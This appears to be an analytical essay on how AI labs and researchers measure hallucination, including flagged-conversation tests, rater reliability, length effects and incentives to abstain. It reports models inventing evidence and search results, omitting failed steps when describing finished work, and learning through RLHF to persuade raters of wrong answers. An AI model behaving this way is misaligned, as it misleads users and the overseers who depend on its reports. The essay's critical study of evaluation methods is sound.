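The GPT-5 report does link a specific reward to one kind of fabrication. Earlier models sometimes invented search results when their browsing tool had failed, or answered questions about an image that the user had forgotten to attach. OpenAI put gpt-5-thinking in situations like these during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The table shows how often each model's response was deceptive in three tests.

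| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The reward is a likely cause of these very large improvements. But the tests closely resemble the training situations, so they don't show how much the model's behavior improved in other situations. OpenAI also tested the model on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable or badly posed. The share of these questions on which it abstained rose only from 44% to 53%.

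### Tests built from users' complaints

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5.5 Instant. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said the new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

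Both figures are relative, so they could describe a fall from 20% to about 10% or from 2% to about 1%. "Fewer claims" could also refer to either the number of wrong claims or their share of all claims. If OpenAI used the number, shorter answers would improve the result, as they did for gpt-5-main.

OpenAI used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors to train GPT-4's reward model, and later made such conversations its regular test of factuality. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes the test. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond. It then reports how often the response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported.

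GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported errors significantly less often. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gains were largest at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning.

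These conversations have an advantage over invented questions because a real person wanted the answer and noticed that it was wrong. They are harder than ordinary conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher. They also leave out any fabrication that the user believed. Users are unlikely to report a false legal citation that looks plausible, so a model could do well on this test and still make the most harmful kind of error.

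The selection can also favour the new model. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong, but only 50 of those errors are on the same questions. Users of the older model flag all 100 of its errors. If both models then repeat their answers to those 100 questions, the older one gets 100 wrong and the newer one 50. The newer model appears to have halved the error rate, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. TruthfulQA has a similar bias against GPT-3, because its questions were partly selected for GPT-3's failure to answer them correctly.

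How much this matters depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI says only that they were "prior models". If most of the complaints were about models several generations old, the comparison between the predecessor and the new model would be nearly fair. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol do look a little like the invented example. It avoided many of the reported errors but made almost as many errors overall, so it must often have replaced a known error with a new one.

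This explains Astra's result less easily, because its overall error rate also fell substantially. But the size of that fall appears only in a chart, and the written description of the test omits the number of conversations, the grader, and whether OpenAI kept the conversations out of training. That last omission matters because OpenAI had trained GPT-4's reward model on the same kind of material. Neither measure includes how often a model declined to answer.

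The baseline is also uncertain, because "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either of two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to that family, introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT use, while the July version stayed in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI says that comparison figures in the Astra card may come from later versions of a model than the one it first released.

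### Shorter answers from the smaller GPT-6 models

Later in September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. Both made "substantially fewer" errors on the flagged conversations than the GPT-5.6 models with the same names. A separate health test in the same document suggests one possible reason. The average length of the answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, was as follows:

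| | GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 1,764 characters | 977 characters | −45% |
| Luna | 1,930 characters | 1,255 characters | −35% |
| Astra (compared with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1,764 characters | 1,760 characters | almost none |

Shorter answers lower the response-level error rate even if the accuracy of individual claims doesn't change. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, 34% of answers with eight claims will contain an error, compared with about 20% of answers with 45% fewer claims (4.4). If Sol's answers to the flagged conversations shrank as much as its health answers did, its error rate could have fallen by about 40% without any gain in accuracy. Astra's health answers were about as long as its predecessor's, so its improvement is more likely to be real.

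Long answers tend to earn more points on HealthBench, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length and prints the average length next to them. It reports no such adjustment for the hallucination test, where writing less helps a model's score.

### A forecast from ordinary conversations

OpenAI also tried to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automatic judge then looked for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts, using the model's private reasoning as evidence.

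This sample avoids the selection problem of the flagged conversations. The predicted rates from it were 10% lower for concealed uncertainty and about 30% lower for misrepresentation of finished work. OpenAI's discussion implies that the predicted rate of fabricated facts rose, since it mentions this category when explaining why the increases are not a serious concern. Its reasons are that the overall rate is very low and that the judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision, so a larger share of the cases it flags are false alarms.

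The increase should probably carry little weight. OpenAI does not list it among the changes that passed its lenient test of statistical significance. When OpenAI used the same method to estimate GPT-5.5 rates it could already measure, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. A judge that relies on the model's reasoning will also mainly catch cases where the model shows signs of knowing it is inventing something, which are rarer than honest mistakes. Still, a slight improvement on the flagged conversations and a possible worsening on ordinary ones is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 made things up less than GPT-5.5.

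### Astra's published hallucination rate

The launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a single hallucination rate, which changed twice in just over a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, an article for the magazine *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page.

| Version of the post | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, first copies | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |
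| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 9.4% | 2.0% | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. For Astra, that variation is as large as the whole rate. The two models' rates also fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned exactly to their original values, which looks more like a switch between two test setups than random variation.

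Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol is large in every version, so the direction of the result is fairly certain, but its size is less so. According to a note on the post, the scores were the highest at any level of reasoning effort, so a user on a faster setting may get less accurate answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

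It is also unclear whether this rate was measured on the flagged conversations. OpenAI expects error rates on those to be far higher than in normal use, and 4.2% would be surprisingly low for conversations chosen because earlier models had failed on them. If the rate does come from that test, Astra gave an entirely correct response in about 96% of the flagged conversations; otherwise, the launch post's figure is even less well documented.

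### From GPT-6.1 Terra to GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept using the flagged conversations as a test through October. Its 7 October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on them, as does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI also used factuality to promote Terra, promising "a significant step up on factuality and coding" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. The model replaced GPT-5.6 Terra, from the previous generation.

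Factuality was less prominent when GPT-6.2 came out in November. The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, web design, code and cybersecurity, and none mentions hallucination or accuracy.

OpenAI did highlight a change in how the models report on their own work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing what they had done.

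A user who reads that a task is finished, with no mention of the step that failed, is misinformed, even though an omission isn't a hallucination. The omission is also a setback in an area where the previous generation had improved. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. When reporting on coding work, Sol made misleading statements four times as often. Behaviour can evidently get worse from one release to the next even when a developer is deliberately training it.

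### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's reports rely more on public question sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers several of them. The page reports that Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and scored 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 areas of economic importance. Mythos Preview is older than Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model that OpenAI compared with Astra in September 2026.

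A third test measured factual errors in 12 languages using ECLeKTic, a Google dataset. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so a model asked in another language has to transfer the fact between languages. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared, partly because it tended to say that it was unsure. Unlike OpenAI's test on flagged conversations, Anthropic's test separates errors from abstentions.

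The reports differ in most of the ways that matter for a comparison:

| Report | How the prompts were chosen | Who graded | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Designed by OpenAI to be difficult | Not stated | Not reported |
| GPT-5, main test | Representative of ChatGPT use | Judge model, checked by people | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Flagged by users as containing errors | Not stated | Not reported |
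| Claude Mythos Preview | Public question sets | Not stated | Separate category on the multilingual test |

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it also reported 72.1% accuracy on the short questions in SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is close to the score for Mythos Preview, but comparing how often the two models make things up would also require their abstention rates.

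## How reliable the human labels are

OpenAI defended its use of a judge model for GPT-5 by arguing that the judge caught more factual errors than people did. If people miss many errors, that also casts doubt on the earlier comparisons of models before and after RLHF, which depended on raters recognising fabrications. Those comparisons can still be valid if raters miss errors equally often for both models, but raters seem to overlook more errors in confident writing, and RLHF changes how a model writes.

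### Agreement between raters

InstructGPT's raters agreed on 72.6% of choices between two outputs. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better output with probability *a*, two raters agree with probability *a*² + (1−*a*)². On that assumption, 72.6% agreement means that each rater is right about 84% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so roughly one in six of those labels would have trained the reward model to prefer the worse output.

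These figures from Ouyang and colleagues cover overall preference, not the hallucination label. As the nearest substitute, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowd workers similar yes/no questions about chatbot answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious at a glance, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to find.

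When a label is rare, raw agreement can be high even if the raters are guessing. Two raters who each flag 10% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them, and two who always tick "no error" without checking will agree on all of them.

Raters who often agree can therefore still make the same mistakes. OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. This small drop suggests that the reward models did not just learn individual raters' quirks, but the drop would also have been small if all five groups tended to believe the same plausible falsehoods.

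OpenAI generally told its raters to skip outputs they lacked the expertise to judge. That was sensible, but it may have left some of the hardest-to-spot fabrications unrated.

### How mistakes change a measured gap

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers contain a fabrication. Raters catch a share *s* of those answers and wrongly flag a share *f* of the clean ones. The measured rate is then:

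*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If *s* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*), so labeling mistakes make it smaller. If *s* or *f* depends on how a model writes, the measured gap can be too large, appear where there is no true gap, or have the wrong sign. The table shows four invented cases.

| Case | Caught, before and after | Wrongly flagged | True rate | Measured rate |
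|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes for both models | 70%, 70% | 10% | 40% → 20% | 34% → 22% |
| Missed errors only, equally often | 50%, 50% | 0% | 40% → 20% | 20% → 10% |
| New style hides errors | 60%, 30% | 0% | 20% → 20% | 12% → 6% |
| New style hides errors, model gets worse | 60%, 30% | 0% | 20% → 25% | 12% → 7.5% |

In the second case, raters miss half of all fabrications, but a developer would still be right to say that the rate had halved. Missed errors therefore distort relative claims fairly little, while false alarms distort them more. In the third case, a developer would report the same halving even though nothing had improved.

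More ratings reduce the random noise in both measured rates, but they don't remove a bias towards one style.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether style affects how many errors people notice. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included an instruction to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. The raters never saw these instructions.

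Crowd workers checked 1,500 answers for several kinds of error, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. The table shows the share of answers marked as having a factual error, excluding refusals.

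| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. A developer who relied on the crowd's labels would conclude that telling a model to sound authoritative had halved its factual errors.

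The researchers' own rates are less certain than they look in the table. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference they found between cautious and assertive answers (about 1.6 standard errors) could be chance. They also knew what they were testing, which might have made them check assertive answers more closely. But the crowd's shortfall on assertive answers is nearly four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

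Part of the shortfall may come from how Hosking and colleagues combined the labels. Each answer in their first experiment had four ratings, and they took the most common verdict, or the average if there was a tie. The second experiment had a similar setup. If each of four raters independently caught 30% of the errors, this method would record only about 22%. Individual workers may therefore have caught more errors than the combined labels show.

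As a check, the experiment also showed raters some answers that a model had written for other prompts. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the question. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other labels. GPT-3 often failed to do the task its customers had set, so the same effect could have inflated its 41% rate of made-up information.

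Style matters during training too. In the first experiment, a separate group of raters scored each answer's overall quality. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In the second, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. A reward model fitted to such scores could teach a language model to sound confident, and raters would then catch fewer of its errors.

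It is less clear whether RLHF usually does this. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than the other models, most of which had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

InstructGPT hedged too much. Crowd workers flagged cautious answers more often than ordinary ones, while the TruthfulQA judge tended to score caveats as true. The hedging could therefore have raised InstructGPT's error rate when people graded it and lowered it when the judge did.

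### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers from an SFT model before and after reinforcement learning.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five native English speakers recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

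Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The table shows how often people accepted the model's wrong answers, counting only questions it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

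| Task and reward | SFT | After reinforcement learning | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

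The raters' comments suggest some reasons for this. Both reading models invented evidence, but the SFT model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer. The trained model invented official-looking quotations and statistics, and one rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read and often passed the few tests that raters had time to write. Raters used the full three minutes on both reading models and wrote slightly more tests for the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier.

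The time limit makes the result hard to apply to careful fact-checking. Raters would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so most must have searched the passage or relied on the argument. The models were also small, at 7 billion parameters, and had to argue for one of two answers even when they had no basis for choosing.

The training setup has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check whether it had, so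 persuasiveness was almost the only thing the reward model could reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The original study's first author defended the missing passage as deliberate, saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either.

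Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more wrong answers from the corrected model. They did not retrain the programming models either, although they found that the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

The original ratings are still valid measurements of how people judged those particular models. They show that reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward does not depend on the facts, but not that ordinary RLHF does this whenever raters are short of time. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this interpretation. When they rewarded the model only for being correct, it became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

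A reward model that isn't given the passage resembles a rater who judges answers to open questions by plausibility, since neither checks the answer against a source. If a user asks for the history of a small town and the rater doesn't look anything up, the reward can only reflect how believable the answer sounds. The original setup may therefore be a better guide to open-domain fabrication than to the tasks with a source text that it was meant to represent.

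### With and without the evidence at hand

People agree well about facts when they are given the relevant text. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), two people judged whether a text supported each of a series of separate facts, and they agreed 92% of the time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators labelled 50 claims using the passages that the original annotators had relied on, and their labels and the original ones all matched for 94% of the claims. *CAAFC* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement between the majority view of three postgraduate volunteers and the unanimous verdict of several models when the volunteers judged each claim using only the stronger of two supplied pieces of evidence.

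InstructGPT's raters could also check answers against the source on tasks that had one, which is a reason to trust those labels more than labels on open questions. But a rater who has the source may not use it. Hosking's crowd workers also had to mark answers that misrepresented the prompt, such as a summary that changed what an article said. Although the evidence was on the screen, they flagged only 5.0% of ordinary answers, while the researchers flagged 15.2%. For assertive answers, the rates were 2.6% and 19.3%.

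The crowd's rate was about a third of the researchers' for ordinary answers and about an eighth for assertive ones. A difference of that size between GPT-3 and InstructGPT could explain the whole fall from 41% to 21%. It probably doesn't, because OpenAI trained its contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat and worked with them throughout the project, but OpenAI didn't publish any measurement of how many made-up details the contractors caught.

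Open questions are harder because the rater first has to find the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, the original annotation of each claim cost about $7.50. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models, with eight claims per answer, would cost about $24,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Checking all the answers used to train InstructGPT's reward model would have cost nearly $8 million, with 33,000 prompts, at least four answers per prompt and eight claims per answer. This difference in cost may be why a company would check facts carefully in an evaluation but let raters judge by plausibility in training.

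Even specialists struggle if the claims are difficult enough. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check long research reports written by AI. Each had published a peer-reviewed paper in the field and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had planted an error in 120 of these, such as a reversed cause and effect or a misattributed citation.

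Even though the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, they judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Of these claims, 120 were planted errors and 23 were true. The specialists missed at least 33 of the errors (28%) if they wrongly flagged every true claim, and as many as 56 (47%) if they flagged none of them.

The result shows that hiring experts isn't enough to produce reliable labels. It doesn't give an error rate for raters in general, because these claims were much harder to check than a typical chatbot answer, and many depended on evidence spread across several papers.

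### People and machine checkers

Huang and colleagues then showed the specialists the verdicts and reasons of an AI checker that could search the web. The checker alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, compared with the specialists' 61%. After reviewing its reasons, the specialists reached 80%. They corrected 32 of their earlier mistakes and abandoned only four correct answers. After two more rounds, with stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

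People were therefore better at reviewing a reasoned verdict than at reaching their own from scratch. The specialists also rejected the checker's wrong verdict in 19 cases where their own answer had been right. These results give some support to OpenAI's view that its judge found errors that people had missed, although the 75% agreement between the judge and people doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Huang's study could determine who was right because the errors had been planted.

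However, the comparison depends heavily on the machine checker. SAFE, a checker published in 2024, splits an answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each one and judges it from the short extracts in the results. On Huang's research reports, it was right 55.9% of the time. A newer system that read whole documents and asked follow-up questions reached 83.4% with the same underlying model. That score may be too high, because the specialists had used the newer system's verdicts while revising the labels.

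SAFE's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It correctly labelled only 40.6% of the supported claims, apparently because it tended to mark a claim as unsupported when its search found nothing useful. VeriScore, another search-based checker that Huang and colleagues tested, correctly labelled 37.0%.

A hurried person can therefore accept a false claim because it sounds right, while a simple search tool can reject a true one because it can't find a page about it. The tool's mistakes can also favour one model. If RLHF leads a model to state well-known facts and leave out obscure ones, search will confirm more of its claims even if claims of both kinds are equally accurate.

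Judge models also differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with human labels. One annotator labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported. The researchers attributed this to GPT-5.2's stricter treatment of overstated claims. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. Two people in the same study agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, so some of the disputed claims were probably borderline for anyone. Two people also audited the automatic labels for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), using search results and, for biographies, Wikipedia passages. They agreed with each other on 78% to 84% of labels.

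*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI annotators with checking tools chose the more accurate of two long answers more often than ordinary human annotators did. Even without tools, GPT-4o agreed with the known correct choices 63% of the time with one prompt and 78% with another. The prompt can matter as much as the choice of AI judge, so a developer's report of a judge's results is incomplete without it.

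### Hiding the name and reducing the bias

Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still be swayed by its style, such as a confident tone or a neat quotation. Hosking's raters never saw the instructions about style, and Wen's didn't know which model had been through reinforcement learning, but both groups missed more errors in some kinds of answers than in others.

To remove the style before anyone rates the answers, researchers can split each answer into separate claims, rewrite them as plain sentences and mix the claims from both models together. *Right Answers, Wrong States* used roughly this method, with annotators judging each fact separately. The rewriting needs care, because removing "may" from "she may have been born in Leeds" changes the claim. If annotators also record the passage they based each verdict on, a second person can check the label without repeating the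 search.

Adding raters can reduce the share of fabrications caught if they decide by majority vote. If each rater independently catches 30% of fabrications, a majority of three would catch only 22%, because most fabrications that anyone notices are noticed by only one rater, who is outvoted. Treating any single flag as a reason to investigate is better. Four such raters would together flag 76% of fabrications, but they would also raise more false alarms, so someone would have to check each flagged claim against evidence.

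Planted errors can measure the bias itself. Researchers would insert known errors into answers from both models, keeping each model's style, and record what share the raters catch. They would also include answers known to be correct, to measure false alarms. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives an estimate of the true rate:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

In the table's third invented example, the measured rates were 12% and 6%. If planted errors showed that raters caught 60% of one model's fabrications and 30% of the other's, the formula would give 20% for both, so there would be no improvement. With 100 planted errors per model, each catch rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The correction also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

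Researchers could compare answers of similar length. A rater with three minutes has 36 seconds per claim if an answer makes five claims, but only 12 seconds if it makes fifteen. Longer answers may therefore contain more errors while raters are less likely to notice each one. Giving raters a fixed time per claim would remove that difference, even when the answers can't be made equally long.

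## Fewer errors or fewer answers: hedging, refusal and shorter replies

Even if raters catch every fabrication, they cannot tell from the error rate alone why a model makes fewer errors after RLHF. The model may answer more questions correctly, or it may decline more questions, hedge more or write less. InstructGPT became more cautious in some ways, but other models declined fewer questions after fine-tuning and gave more wrong answers. Several studies found that reward models, and to some extent raters, give lower scores to answers that express doubt. RLHF can make a model more or less cautious, depending largely on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the reward for a wrong guess.

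### InstructGPT's hedged answers

When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately, because it depended on factors such as the cannonball's density and what the pumpkin is made of. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode.

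GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and pulls the cannonball in. InstructGPT clearly made fewer false statements, but its answer is not much use to someone who wants to know what happens to the pumpkin.

The researchers suspected that hedging like this came partly from the instruction to reward "epistemic humility". That is plausible, but they don't report testing it by training a second model under different instructions.

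Hedging did not always stop InstructGPT from making things up. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated a reply that began and ended with caveats, first that there was no clear answer and finally that hard scientific evidence was lacking. Between them was the claim that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The experts are invented, and the caveats make the claim sound more careful than it is. OpenAI warned against this sort of reply in its instructions for the final evaluation. Under those instructions, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise instead of answering that it's "not totally clear".

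The researchers chose both prompts to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't show how common such answers were. Evans and colleagues noticed the same behavior in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclaimers were "sometimes appropriate and sometimes bogus".

TruthfulQA results show roughly how much of the improvement came from caution. The table gives the judge models' scores for the largest models. The prompts had no example questions and included the cautious instruction, which tells the model to answer "I have no comment" when it is uncertain.

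| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful, uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22.6% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| SFT | 25.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 38.2% | 49.7% | 12.1% |
| InstructGPT | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning alone gave 31 percentage points fewer false answers than GPT-3. Uninformative answers rose by 15 points and informative true ones by 16, so about half of the improvement came from uninformative answers. For the SFT model, about two-thirds of the improvement came from uninformative answers. InstructGPT gave slightly fewer uninformative answers than GPT-3, so on these figures none of its improvement came from declining to answer.

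These scores probably understate the effect of caution, because the informativeness judge tended to overrate long answers like the one about the pumpkin. The models had also been told to say "I have no comment" if unsure, and following that instruction is different from hedging on a simple question when nobody has asked for caution.

### Declining half the questions on SimpleQA

In their post on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last is calculated from them.

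| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate when answering | 76% | 54% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini but slightly fewer correct ones, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

The newer model declined questions selectively, answering 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. If o4-mini had also declined 52% of the questions, but at random, it would have answered about 12% correctly and 36% incorrectly. If it had declined only questions it would have got wrong, it would have kept all its correct answers (24%) and given 24% incorrect ones. The newer model's results are close to this best case, so if the two models know about equally much, the newer one is very good at choosing when to answer.

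The figures do not show whether the two models have equal knowledge, because they do not include how gpt-5-thinking-mini would have answered the questions it declined. If it had guessed at all of them and got one in 26 right, it would have matched o4-mini's 24%. If it had got one in five right, its total would have been 32%, meaning it had considerably more knowledge than o4-mini but was less good at recognising when it was right. OpenAI could find out by making the model answer every question.

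These are also separate models, and the post does not describe how their training differed, so this is not a comparison before and after RLHF. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini is also a reasoning model and almost never declined, so the ability to reason does not alone make a model cautious. The model also needs an incentive to decline, which in reinforcement learning comes from the reward.

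### When a guess pays

In the scoring rule from Kalai's paper, the confidence threshold determines the penalty for an error. The rule also works in reverse. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

A small penalty for errors can be enough to discourage guesses that are very unlikely to be right. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly. Guessing stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/364 (about 0.3%) of the credit for a correct one.

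The same applies to the SimpleQA comparison. Out of 100 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*c* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*c*, so the newer model scores higher when *c* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. For a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one (*c* = 1), the scores are −4 and −51. Even the more cautious model guessed too much for this user, since a model that declined every question would score 0.

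In RLHF, an abstention seldom earns exactly nothing, because raters like or dislike it to some degree. If it earns *a* points, the model should answer when:

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

The table shows the threshold when an error costs one point.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 or lower | 0% (always guess) |

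OpenAI's instruction to reward humility would raise *a*, and raters who find "I don't know" unhelpful would lower it. Either could happen even if raters punished mistakes just as severely as before. Real reward models do not use this neat scale, and a hedged answer falls between an answer and an abstention, but the incentive is similar. The 2026 experiment that varied the reward for "I don't know" showed the effect of this incentive.

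### The penalty for sounding unsure

Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a penalty on hedging in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They had the model score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about countries' capitals. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing doubt −1.86.

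In the datasets of compared answers used to train that reward model, wording that expressed doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with such wording 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters did not favour strong certainty either.

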